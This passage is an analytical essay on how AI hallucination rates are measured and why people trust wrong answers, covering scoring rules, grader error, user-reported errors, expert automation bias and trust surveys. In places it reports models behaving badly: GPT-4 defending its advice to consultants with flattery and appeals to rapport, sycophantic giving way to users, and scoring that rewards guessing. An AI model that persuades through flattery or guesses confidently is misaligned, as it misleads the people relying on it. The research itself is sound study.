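How an audit treats questions that a model declines to answer can change the result more than any difference in what the models know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other rows.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
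|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The two models could recall about equally many of the facts, but gpt-5-thinking-mini usually declined to answer when it couldn't recall one, while o4-mini nearly always guessed.

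Suppose instead that the score is the percentage of right answers minus λ times the percentage of wrong ones. Then gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ and o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher when λ is above 2/49, or about 0.04. This makes it the better model if a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

OpenAI argues that accuracy scores encourage developers to build models that guess. A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of getting the point if it names a date, and no chance if it declines to answer. If a wrong answer loses λ points, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance p of being right satisfies p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ/(1 + λ). If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

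Like accuracy scores, users' impressions may depend on how often an assistant gives the right answer. A user who judges assistants this way would find these two models about equally good. She might even prefer o4-mini if refusals annoy her and she doesn't notice the wrong answers. An auditor who reports only the share of wrong answers would rank o4-mini lower.

The cautious model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, shouldn't be praised too much, because the last row of the table shows that it was wrong more than half the time when it did answer. For models of this size, SimpleQA was far harder than most people's questions, and OpenAI says some other models score close to 100% on it. But on this test, a user who assumed that the model's answers were reliable because it often declined to answer would have been badly misled.

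### Who marks the answers

In the BMJ Open audit, two experts in each field rated the answers against criteria set in advance. Full Fact's staff marked theirs by hand. OpenAI uses an AI model with web access to look for factual errors, so it can check far more answers. Each method has biases. Experts may mark answers harshly when they know an AI wrote them, as Shekar and colleagues found with physicians, and an AI grader can miss the same errors as the model it is marking.

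A grader's mistakes matter more as models improve. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of wrong answers the grader catches and f the share of right answers it marks as wrong. The grader will report

measured rate = e·s + (1 − e)·f.

If a grader catches 90% of errors and wrongly faults 2% of correct answers, it will report an error rate of about 37% for a model whose true rate is 40%, and nearly all the errors it reports will be real. For a model whose true rate is 1%, the same grader will report almost 3%, nearly three times the true rate, and only about three in ten of the errors it reports will be real.

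OpenAI faced this difficulty in July 2026 when it tried to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT. Its researchers had the model continue past conversations and used another model to look for bad behaviour. OpenAI gave little weight to an apparent increase in fabricated facts, because the overall rate was very low and the judging model is known to be less precise in this category. The judging model also looks for misconduct in the reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol writes before it replies, so the method probably misses false claims when that reasoning contains no sign that they are false.

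Full Fact argues that AI companies "should not be marking their own homework". A company has an interest in reporting a low error rate, and it chooses which tests to publish. But only the company can see what its users ask. Independent auditors usually have to make up their questions, so critics can object that nobody asks such things. Ideally, an independent grader would have access to a random sample of real conversations, but that would raise privacy problems.

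### Errors that users report

OpenAI's recent system cards rely heavily on conversations in which ChatGPT users reported a factual error. The company removes identifying details and has a new model answer instead of the old one. It then checks whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported.

GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on this test than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved substantially on their predecessors. Two OpenAI cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list no other test under hallucinations. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because earlier models made errors in them.

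That warning concerns the number of errors in the collection. The collection is also biased toward errors that users notice, because they can't report the ones they miss. In *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, Al-Sibai quotes a ChatGPT user who wondered how often they had not checked an answer and had "just accept[ed] the wrong information as truth". Any wrong answers the user accepted this way would be missing from OpenAI's collection.

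The simple model shows how large this bias can be. The user's thousand answers contain 48 errors, 30 of them on hard questions. She notices only 12 errors, three of them on hard questions. If she reports all 12, hard questions make up 25% of the reported errors but 62.5% of all errors.

Now suppose the developer eliminates every error on everyday questions and none on hard ones. In a thousand answers, the errors she notices and reports fall by 75%, from 12 to 3, while all errors fall by only 37.5%, from 48 to 30. The errors she misses fall from 36 to 27, but she now notices only a tenth of all errors instead of a quarter. A developer who relied on users' reports alone could make an assistant more accurate and still leave most of the errors that users miss.

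Collections of user-reported errors can also bias comparisons between models. Two models may make equally many errors but mostly on different questions. If the reports came from users of the first model, the collection will contain many of its failures and few of the second's, so the second will look better. The comparison is fairer if the reports come from users of models older than both. This bias could account for some of the improvement in OpenAI's results, though OpenAI has other evidence that its models are improving.

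Some of that evidence comes from OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, which used two further sets of questions, one from ChatGPT conversations with a lot of factual content and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default in ChatGPT, on both of these sets and on the user-reported cases. Since neither additional set depends on users having noticed an error, that improvement can't have come only from fixing obvious mistakes. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI says none of the three sets measures how often errors occur in ordinary use.

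### What different measurements cannot explain

A user can be correct that an assistant is right about 95% of the time and still be unwise to rely on that figure when she asks about a drug. In the simple model, the average error rate is 4.8%, but the rate on the hard tenth of her questions is 30%. Suppose these hard questions are the ones about her health and her taxes, and that a wrong answer to one of them does 20 times as much harm as a wrong answer to an everyday question. Then hard questions account for about 97% of the harm (600 / 618).

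Auditors therefore have a good reason to concentrate on difficult medical questions, even if most people seldom ask such questions. But auditors sometimes, and the people who report their work more often, mistakenly present the resulting error rate as the share of all answers that are wrong.

The choice of questions also cannot explain why people trust wrong answers when they and the graders judge the same answers. In the medical experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers doubted far fewer answers than physicians faulted. Different standards may explain some of that difference, because the physicians could have marked answers down for omissions that the readers didn't mind. But different standards don't explain well the results of the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which each question had a single correct answer and readers still struggled to tell right answers from wrong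 ones.

OpenAI's 2025 measurements also fit this view poorly, because they used questions from ChatGPT traffic rather than questions designed to cause errors. GPT-4o made a major error in 20.6% of its answers. If errors are independent, a person who gets ten answers has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one major error (1 − 0.794¹⁰). Yet in the survey by Ryser and colleagues, roughly a fifth of users said they had never come across a hallucination, and another 14% weren't sure.

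The comparison is loose because the people in the survey used various models, and some may have used them mainly to polish their writing. In later cards, OpenAI describes its main set of questions as coming from conversations heavy in factual content. If the 2025 questions were similar, the error rate across all ChatGPT answers would have been lower. But even at a rate of 5%, someone who received 50 answers would have a 92% chance of getting at least one major error, so many of the people who remembered none had probably missed some.

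Differences in measurement explain much of the disagreement between audits, and they may explain a large part of the gap between trust and audited error rates for people who mostly ask easy questions. To find out how large, researchers could ask people how often their assistant is right, then have experts grade a random sample of the answers those people received. If differences in measurement explained the whole gap, the two figures would match once the experts and users agreed on what counts as an error.

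## Does knowing the subject protect a reader from well-written errors?

In the studies so far, experts resist an assistant's wrong answers better than novices do, but they still accept many of them and sometimes give up a right answer of their own. Experts should catch the errors if users miss them for lack of knowledge, but should miss many if the cause is good writing.

People can also have knowledge and not use it while reading. A Tolkien fan who would say at once, if asked, that Sam is Frodo's gardener may read straight past a sentence that gives the job to Pippin. The detection rate is therefore a product:

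share of errors noticed = share she knows enough to notice × share of those that she does notice

A reader who notices 30% of errors may know enough to recognize 90% of them but notice only a third of those she could recognize. Or she may know enough to recognize only a third of the errors and notice 90% of those. Teaching her more about the subject would help a great deal in the second case but hardly at all in the first.

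### The Lord of the Rings experiment

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University recruited people who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*. These fans read chatbot conversations that varied in fluency and in whether they contained hallucinations. Most missed the errors. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, the fans rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

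The tie shows that fluency raised the fans' ratings about as much as accuracy did, but not that the fans ignored accuracy. As a hypothetical example, suppose readers give a curt, wrong chatbot 5 out of 10, and fluency and accuracy each add one point. A fluent, wrong chatbot and a curt, correct one would then both get 6. They would also tie if each quality added three points or nothing. Some fans may also have marked the curt chatbot down for being unhelpful, without doubting what it told them.

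Most of the fans missed the errors even though they knew the books, which makes the result more telling. But passing the quiz showed only that they knew a good deal about Middle-earth, and they may not have known the particular facts the chatbot got wrong. Because everyone had passed, the experiment also can't show how much worse other people would have done. Lay users do seem to respond to style in a similar way. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it was wrong.

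### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

Professionals know more than fans and have more reason to use what they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult conventional sources and suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the suggestions for three patients.

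| Measure | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These are averages over all six patients, so they don't show how the physicians did when the advice was wrong. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients without errors, the second group got about 62% of the other three right (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Some physicians in that group never saw the errors, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. If those who didn't consult it scored as well as the group with error-free suggestions, those who did got roughly half of the flawed cases right.

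The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference is probably due to good suggestions helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. In that study, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations also made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

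None of this shows that good writing was to blame, since people also defer to machines that write nothing. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. They first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

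| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists were less than three points apart when the AI's suggestions were right, and almost 26 points apart when they were wrong. Experience therefore made a large difference only when the AI failed, and an evaluation with few such cases would have missed it. Yet even very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong, although the AI gave only a category on a scale, with no fluent argument to persuade them. According to the review, assured, fluent language plausibly makes automation bias worse, but no known study has tested this directly.

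### When experts give up a right answer

An expert who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not have known the right one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come closer to showing whether experts lacked the knowledge or didn't use it, because they had 46 dermatology physicians answer each question before seeing any advice. Each physician took 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the choice of an AI system built on the open model Llama-4 Scout, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

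On average, the system raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer. Whether they did so depended heavily on how they judged the citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
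| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Chanda and colleagues think the dangerous citations are those that match the topic without establishing the claim. A passage may discuss the right disease and drug but lack the fact that settles the question. The physicians saw support in the text that wasn't there. They can't have been deferring to a prestigious source, because the researchers had removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook.

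The evidence is limited to 48 decisions. Some of the 48 right answers must have been lucky guesses, and it is reasonable to give up a guess. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer, so their doubts about it may have partly shaped the ratings. A dermatologist who is certain that the AI is wrong is unlikely to say that a passage supports it. If doubts did shape the ratings, the 92% would mainly describe physicians who were sure of themselves, and the 34.8% those who weren't.

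Experts who trust their own judgment can also reject good advice along with bad. Physicians who had been wrong rejected the AI's correct answer 36% of the time, and two-thirds of the time when no citation seemed to support it. *AI Consilium* describes an older trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

### Arguing with the model

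Experts who suspect an error often question the assistant about it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study at Boston Consulting Group in which 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified what the model wrote when consultants questioned its advice.

The model mostly defended its original conclusion, first by adding statistics and other supporting details. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. After further questions, it also appealed to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. Its arguments grew more intense as the consultants pushed harder. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which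 is probably everyone in the experiment, with the 72 being those who challenged the model.

Downes, a commentator on the study, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. If it has none, a model that stands by its recommendation isn't necessarily defending an error. The study's classification covers the model's tactics, not how often the consultants gave in.

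Models can fail both in this way and through sycophancy, by giving way to users too easily, although the two findings seem to conflict. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how often models changed a diagnosis when clinicians argued for the right one or for a wrong one. According to its title, clinicians can steer models in either direction. Both failures leave an expert who doubts an answer with much the same problem. Whether the model defends its answer or abandons it, its response is evidence only if it defends right answers more readily than wrong ones. Otherwise, questioning the model only gives her more well-written text to check.

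### How experts judge a source by its details

Experts also judge the source itself, not only single claims. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) studied this with human sources in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*. One hundred people answered trivia questions in categories such as basketball, classic rock and *The Lord of the Rings*, and wrote short descriptions of pictures. Another 160 people, the evaluators, read pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer had done better on the questions. They were right 65% of the time with one description from each writer and 74% with twelve. Someone who knew the writers' scores on half of the questions could have been right only about 79% of the time.

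The evaluators relied on specific statements, meaning those that went beyond what anyone could see in the picture. This was sensible. Writers who got over 90% of the trivia right made about three times as many specific statements as those who got under 50%. But some specific statements were false, such as one that credited Stephen King with *Jurassic Park*. Bower and colleagues fitted the evaluators' choices between writers A and B with the model

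P(choose A) = f(w₀ + 0.32·Δn − 0.36·θ·Δm)

where f is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and w₀ is a constant. Δn is how many more specific statements A made than B, true or false, Δm is how many more false ones, and θ is the evaluator's own score on the subject, from 0 to 1.

An additional true statement adds 0.32 to the sum in brackets. An additional false one raises both Δn and Δm, so it adds 0.32 − 0.36θ. For an evaluator who knows half of the answers, the false statement adds 0.14, so it still makes the writer look more knowledgeable, though a bit less than half as much as a true one would. For an evaluator who knows 90%, it adds almost nothing. Bower and colleagues describe the more knowledgeable evaluators as penalising false statements, but by these estimates the penalty only cancels the credit for being specific.

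Experts can therefore prefer a source that makes mistakes. If w₀ is zero, the same model implies that about 65% of the time, an evaluator who knows 90% of the answers would choose a writer who makes five true statements and one false one over a writer who makes three true ones.

Treating a false detail as nearly neutral evidence of a writer's knowledge is reasonable when the writer is a person. When Bower and colleagues predicted writers' actual knowledge from their statements, each specific statement had a weight of 0.22 and each false one had a weight of −0.26, so the two nearly cancelled out for a detail that was specific but false. The knowledgeable evaluators weighed such details about right, and the others gave too much credit for them. But an AI assistant can supply any number of specific details whether or not it has the facts, as Bower and colleagues point out about AI search engines,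 so a habit that works on people may mislead even experts about AI. The experiment did not test that. Only about 14% of the specific statements were false, and evaluators were judging who knew more, not which statements to believe.

### Which errors experts catch

These results suggest that expertise protects best against errors that contradict a reader's firm beliefs and come with no apparent evidence. The dermatologists resisted 23 of 25 such errors. Expertise protects much less when the wrong answer comes with a relevant-looking citation, or when the expert was unsure to begin with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. This partly applies to specialists reading outside their specialty.

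Time pressure probably makes experts worse at catching well-written errors, though the medical trials don't show it. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, which sets out the registered plan for the Pakistani trial, lists haste, fatigue and overconfidence in technology as possible causes of automation bias. But both groups had the same 75 minutes, so the trial couldn't show whether more time would have helped. Bower and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sultan and colleagues, which found that time pressure made people worse at telling misinformation from truth without making them more inclined to believe things in general. If the same is true of experts, hurried ones would miss more errors and doubt more right answers.

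Prior confidence in the tool may also matter, but there is little evidence on this from experts. All the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. This may have inflated the effect, but there was no comparison group to test that. The feedback experiments described earlier did have one, and students in them abandoned correct answers more readily when the AI had a good record. If experts respond the same way, a long run of correct answers will make them less likely to resist a wrong one.

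### An experiment to separate the causes

Every study described here lacks something that a fair test needs. The Radboud experiment varied fluency and accuracy but had no novices. The Pakistani trial varied only accuracy. Bower and colleagues measured knowledge but did not vary the writing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* also criticizes earlier research on physicians for neglecting how the models' explanations influence their decisions.

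A better experiment would vary knowledge, fluency and accuracy together. Researchers could teach a randomly chosen half of the participants a set of facts and confirm in a separate session that they had learned them. Everyone would then read right and wrong answers about those facts, each in a polished and a plain version with the same claims and length. The lengths should match because readers treat length as a sign of accuracy.

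The two explanations predict different gaps between readers' trust in right answers and their trust in wrong ones. If ignorance is the whole cause, the gap should be large for trained readers and small for the others, however good the writing is. If polish is also a cause, the gap should shrink for trained readers when the writing is polished. For example, trained readers might rate their trust in the plain version at 8 out of 10 for right answers and 4 for wrong ones. Polished scores of 9 and 5 would mean that good writing raises trust but readers can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, while scores of 8 and 7 would mean that it stops them from using what they know. If the gap is small even with plain writing, neither explanation is enough, and deference to the machine becomes the likelier cause. The researchers could test that by telling some participants that a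 person wrote the answers.

Researchers could also ask half of the trained readers to look for errors. Any additional errors this group caught would be ones the other trained readers missed despite knowing enough to notice them.

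## Do people act on the doubts they report?

Many people say in surveys that they don't much trust what AI tells them, yet in experiments people often follow AI answers that are wrong. The surveys suggest undertrust and the experiments suggest overtrust, but both can be true of the same person. For example, someone may tell a pollster that chatbots get a lot wrong and still roast a chicken for the time a chatbot gave.

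If people's words and actions differ like this, researchers need to decide which to compare with an audited error rate. The choice depends partly on what the pollsters asked.

### What people tell pollsters

*How people are using AI while trust lags* (Verasight, 2026) reports an April 2025 poll that asked 1,000 US adults how much of the time they could "trust artificial intelligence (AI) to provide correct information". Of the respondents, 51% chose "some of the time", 12% "none of the time", 29% "most of the time", and 9% "just about always" or "always". These answers give only a rough idea of how accurate respondents thought AI was, since someone who thinks it is right 30% of the time and someone who thinks it is right 70% of the time could both choose "some of the time". Also, 39% of respondents said they did not use AI, which means many were judging it by reputation.

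People who do use chatbots for health information also sound doubtful. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 US adults, 18% of these users called the information extremely or very accurate, and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate (*Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information*, 2026). Most of the rest chose "somewhat accurate". Pew had people rate a source only if they got health information from it at least rarely, which excluded the 59% who never got any from chatbots (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, 2026). Among people who used each of the other sources, 65% rated health care providers as extremely or very accurate, compared with 48% for major health websites and 7% for social media.

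"Somewhat accurate" may be a fair description, so the 18% does not necessarily show undertrust. In the BMJ Open audit described earlier, experts found problems in about half of chatbots' answers to deliberately difficult health questions. If chatbots get 80% of ordinary health questions right, a user can reasonably decline to call them very accurate.

Users can also value a source without thinking it very accurate. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 46% of those who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful. That is far above 18%, although the two surveys were eight months apart and defined users slightly differently.

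The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Of those surveyed, 54% were wary about trusting AI. Yet two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

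The two figures differ sharply, but they cover different people and different kinds of trust. The 54% are members of the public, while employees who use AI at work probably trust it more than average. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people were more sceptical about AI's safety, security and effects on society than about its technical ability. Someone who fears for her job or privacy may say she distrusts AI and still expect its summary of a meeting to be correct.

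Australia shows the same contrast. HCAMag's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* reports that only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI. Yet according to the country summary from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 57% of employees there had "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". That figure is a share of employees, not of answers, so it can include both people who skipped the check on one unimportant email and people who never check anything.

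### Users and non-users

People can act on doubt by not using AI at all. In February 2026 Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults, of whom 49% used chatbots. Among the rest, 45% said "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason they didn't, and 30% said it was a minor one, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal information (54%) were more common major reasons, so distrust of the answers may not be what keeps most of them away.

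Among users, 58% told Pew that chatbots made them more informed and 10% said less informed, though Pew did not ask them the same question about accuracy. In the October health survey, 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots called it extremely or very accurate, compared with 13% of those who got it sometimes or rarely. Surveys that combine all these groups can make regular users look more doubtful than they are.

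Frequent users are also more confident in their own judgment. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026. Among those who used AI for health information at least monthly, 69% were confident that they could tell true information from false when it came from AI, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. KFF did not test whether either group could do this. If frequent users are no better at it, their confidence will lead them to overtrust answers that look correct.

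None of these surveys can show whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it use it more. Both probably happen, and people who give up on AI after a few bad answers no longer count as users.

Refusing to use chatbots doesn't always keep people away from AI answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while only 49% use chatbots. So at least 11% of adults read the summaries but don't use chatbots, which is about a fifth of the 51% who don't use them.

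### Who checks, and when

Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a March 2026 KFF poll in which about 42% of people who had used AI for advice on their physical health said they never followed up with a doctor or other professional. Surveys like this give only a rough idea of how often people check AI answers. Someone who asks about a sore throat and recovers has no reason to see a doctor, and someone who does see a doctor may want treatment rather than a second opinion.

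Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each already displayed with an answer from a chatbot that used GPT-4.1. For every participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most participants were consistent across the six questions. For every question, 82 of them visited websites other than AI tools, and 63 never did. The other 54 visited such sites for some questions but not others. But when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of those 115 may have checked selectively with other AI tools, or in a browser window that the extension did not track. Still, people seem to think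 they check more selectively than they do.

Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked its answer. Their general trust in chatbots did, since those who trusted chatbots less were more likely to consult other sources. General doubts therefore do affect behaviour, but mainly by making someone a person who checks. (The researchers measured trust at the end, when participants who had caught the chatbot making errors might have marked it down, so some of the influence could run the other way.)

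Visiting more websites did not make people significantly more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The answer is Colombia, but some websites give figures that favour Venezuela. Searching would presumably help more on easier questions. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual, so the difference may come from the people rather than the tools.

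Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked its answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained their decisions, and four of those held its cheerfulness against it. Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of right answers, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong answers.

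People probably check less than this in ordinary life, where they don't usually have a search button beside each answer or researchers recording their visits. Most people who began the study quit when they learned they would have to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

### Wrong answers about films

Someone who doubts an answer can check it or say that she doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit that they don't know when AI offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, and the AI model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants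 could always decline to answer.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could ask the AI for advice declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
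|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 843 people, advice on request, stakes repeated at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 853 people, advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time across these three experiments, compared with 27.5% for people without it. That is a drop of about two-thirds, so the AI's advice must have led some participants to give up an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly.

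The experiment with 812 people also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI were right 28% of the time, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy, while people with AI were about 66 points too confident. These averages include ratings from people who had declined to answer, and it isn't clear what they were rating. With money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

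Participants with AI would have done better to decline every question, because answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the last experiment, people with AI and money at stake were right 14% of the time, declined 7% and were wrong 79%, losing an average of 6.5 cents per question. People without AI lost about 0.7 cents. But answering looks like a good bet to somebody who gives her answer a 73.5% chance of being right. On average, these people had little doubt about the answers they saw, so they do not seem to have followed the AI in spite of doubts.

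Payments made people more careful. They asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in one experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in another. They were also right more often. But they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI, even when every question came with a reminder of the payments.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. The researchers had picked questions on which the model failed, and the newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. Someone who has found AI right about three-quarters of the time on films would reasonably be about 75% confident in its answers, which is too high for these six questions but not for film questions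 in general.

In these experiments, the answers themselves gave people little warning of errors, and once an AI had given people an answer, hardly anyone avoided a mistake by saying "I don't know". The experiments don't show that people overtrust AI on average. They also didn't test whether people would decline to answer as rarely if the AI were usually right, though in that case declining less would often be an improvement.

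### When people reject good advice

Older research found that people trusted machines too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described a tendency in forecasting experiments that they called "algorithm aversion". People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

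Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". Lay people changed their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of machines and lose it when they see the machines fail. The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this, since GPT-5 lost much more of its influence after errors than human advisers did. Users who rarely learn of an assistant's errors should therefore lean toward appreciation rather than aversion. The 2015 and 2019 experiments used numerical predictions, so their results may not fully apply to answers in fluent prose.

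People do reject correct answers from today's assistants, as some of the dermatologists described earlier did. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, when the chatbot gave the right answer, participants who thought the question too difficult for it were much less likely to end up with that answer. They were more likely to be right when the chatbot was wrong, but over all six questions their doubts slightly lowered their accuracy. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have been justifying a decision to disagree. One participant wrote that chatbots "were mostly wrong", although the chatbot had given everyone three right answers out of six.

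People may normally reject advice when it comes from another person. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review finding that people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion, although averaging the two opinions would make them more accurate. Participants in their own study did not show that caution toward the AI.

### Why doubt so often fails to change what people do

Part of the gap between reported doubts and behavior comes from what surveys ask and whom they include. A person can be wary of AI because of its effects on jobs, privacy or elections and still expect correct answers from it. Surveys that include people who never rely on chatbots also show more distrust than surveys of users alone would. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the health users in Pew's survey were rating the accuracy of information they had received themselves.

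Another possibility is that people doubt the answers but find that checking costs more than it is worth. Let q be the chance, as a user sees it, that an answer is wrong, s the chance that checking would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of checking. Checking pays only if

q · s · L > c.

Suppose a user thinks 30% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and a five-minute search would expose two-thirds of the errors. Each search then has a 20% chance of exposing an error, so checking is worthwhile only if missing one would lose her more than 25 minutes, or something she values as much. She could sensibly let an assistant she distrusts suggest a film, but check what it says about her medication. Many of the employees who relied on unchecked output may have made a similar judgment, since most employees in the same survey said AI made their work more efficient.

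The film experiments give this explanation some support, because people took the AI's advice less often when errors cost them money. However, people who skip a check to save time should still feel unsure, and participants with AI felt fairly sure. They also didn't need to spend any time to avoid a loss, since declining was free. The all-or-nothing checking in the study by Yazan and colleagues also looks more like habit than a new decision for each question, although people visited websites somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

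The remaining explanation is that people hold a general doubt but don't apply it to the particular answer they are reading. If someone is consistent, her average confidence over a set of answers should equal the share of them that she expects to be right:

(1/n) · Σᵢ pᵢ = expected share of right answers,

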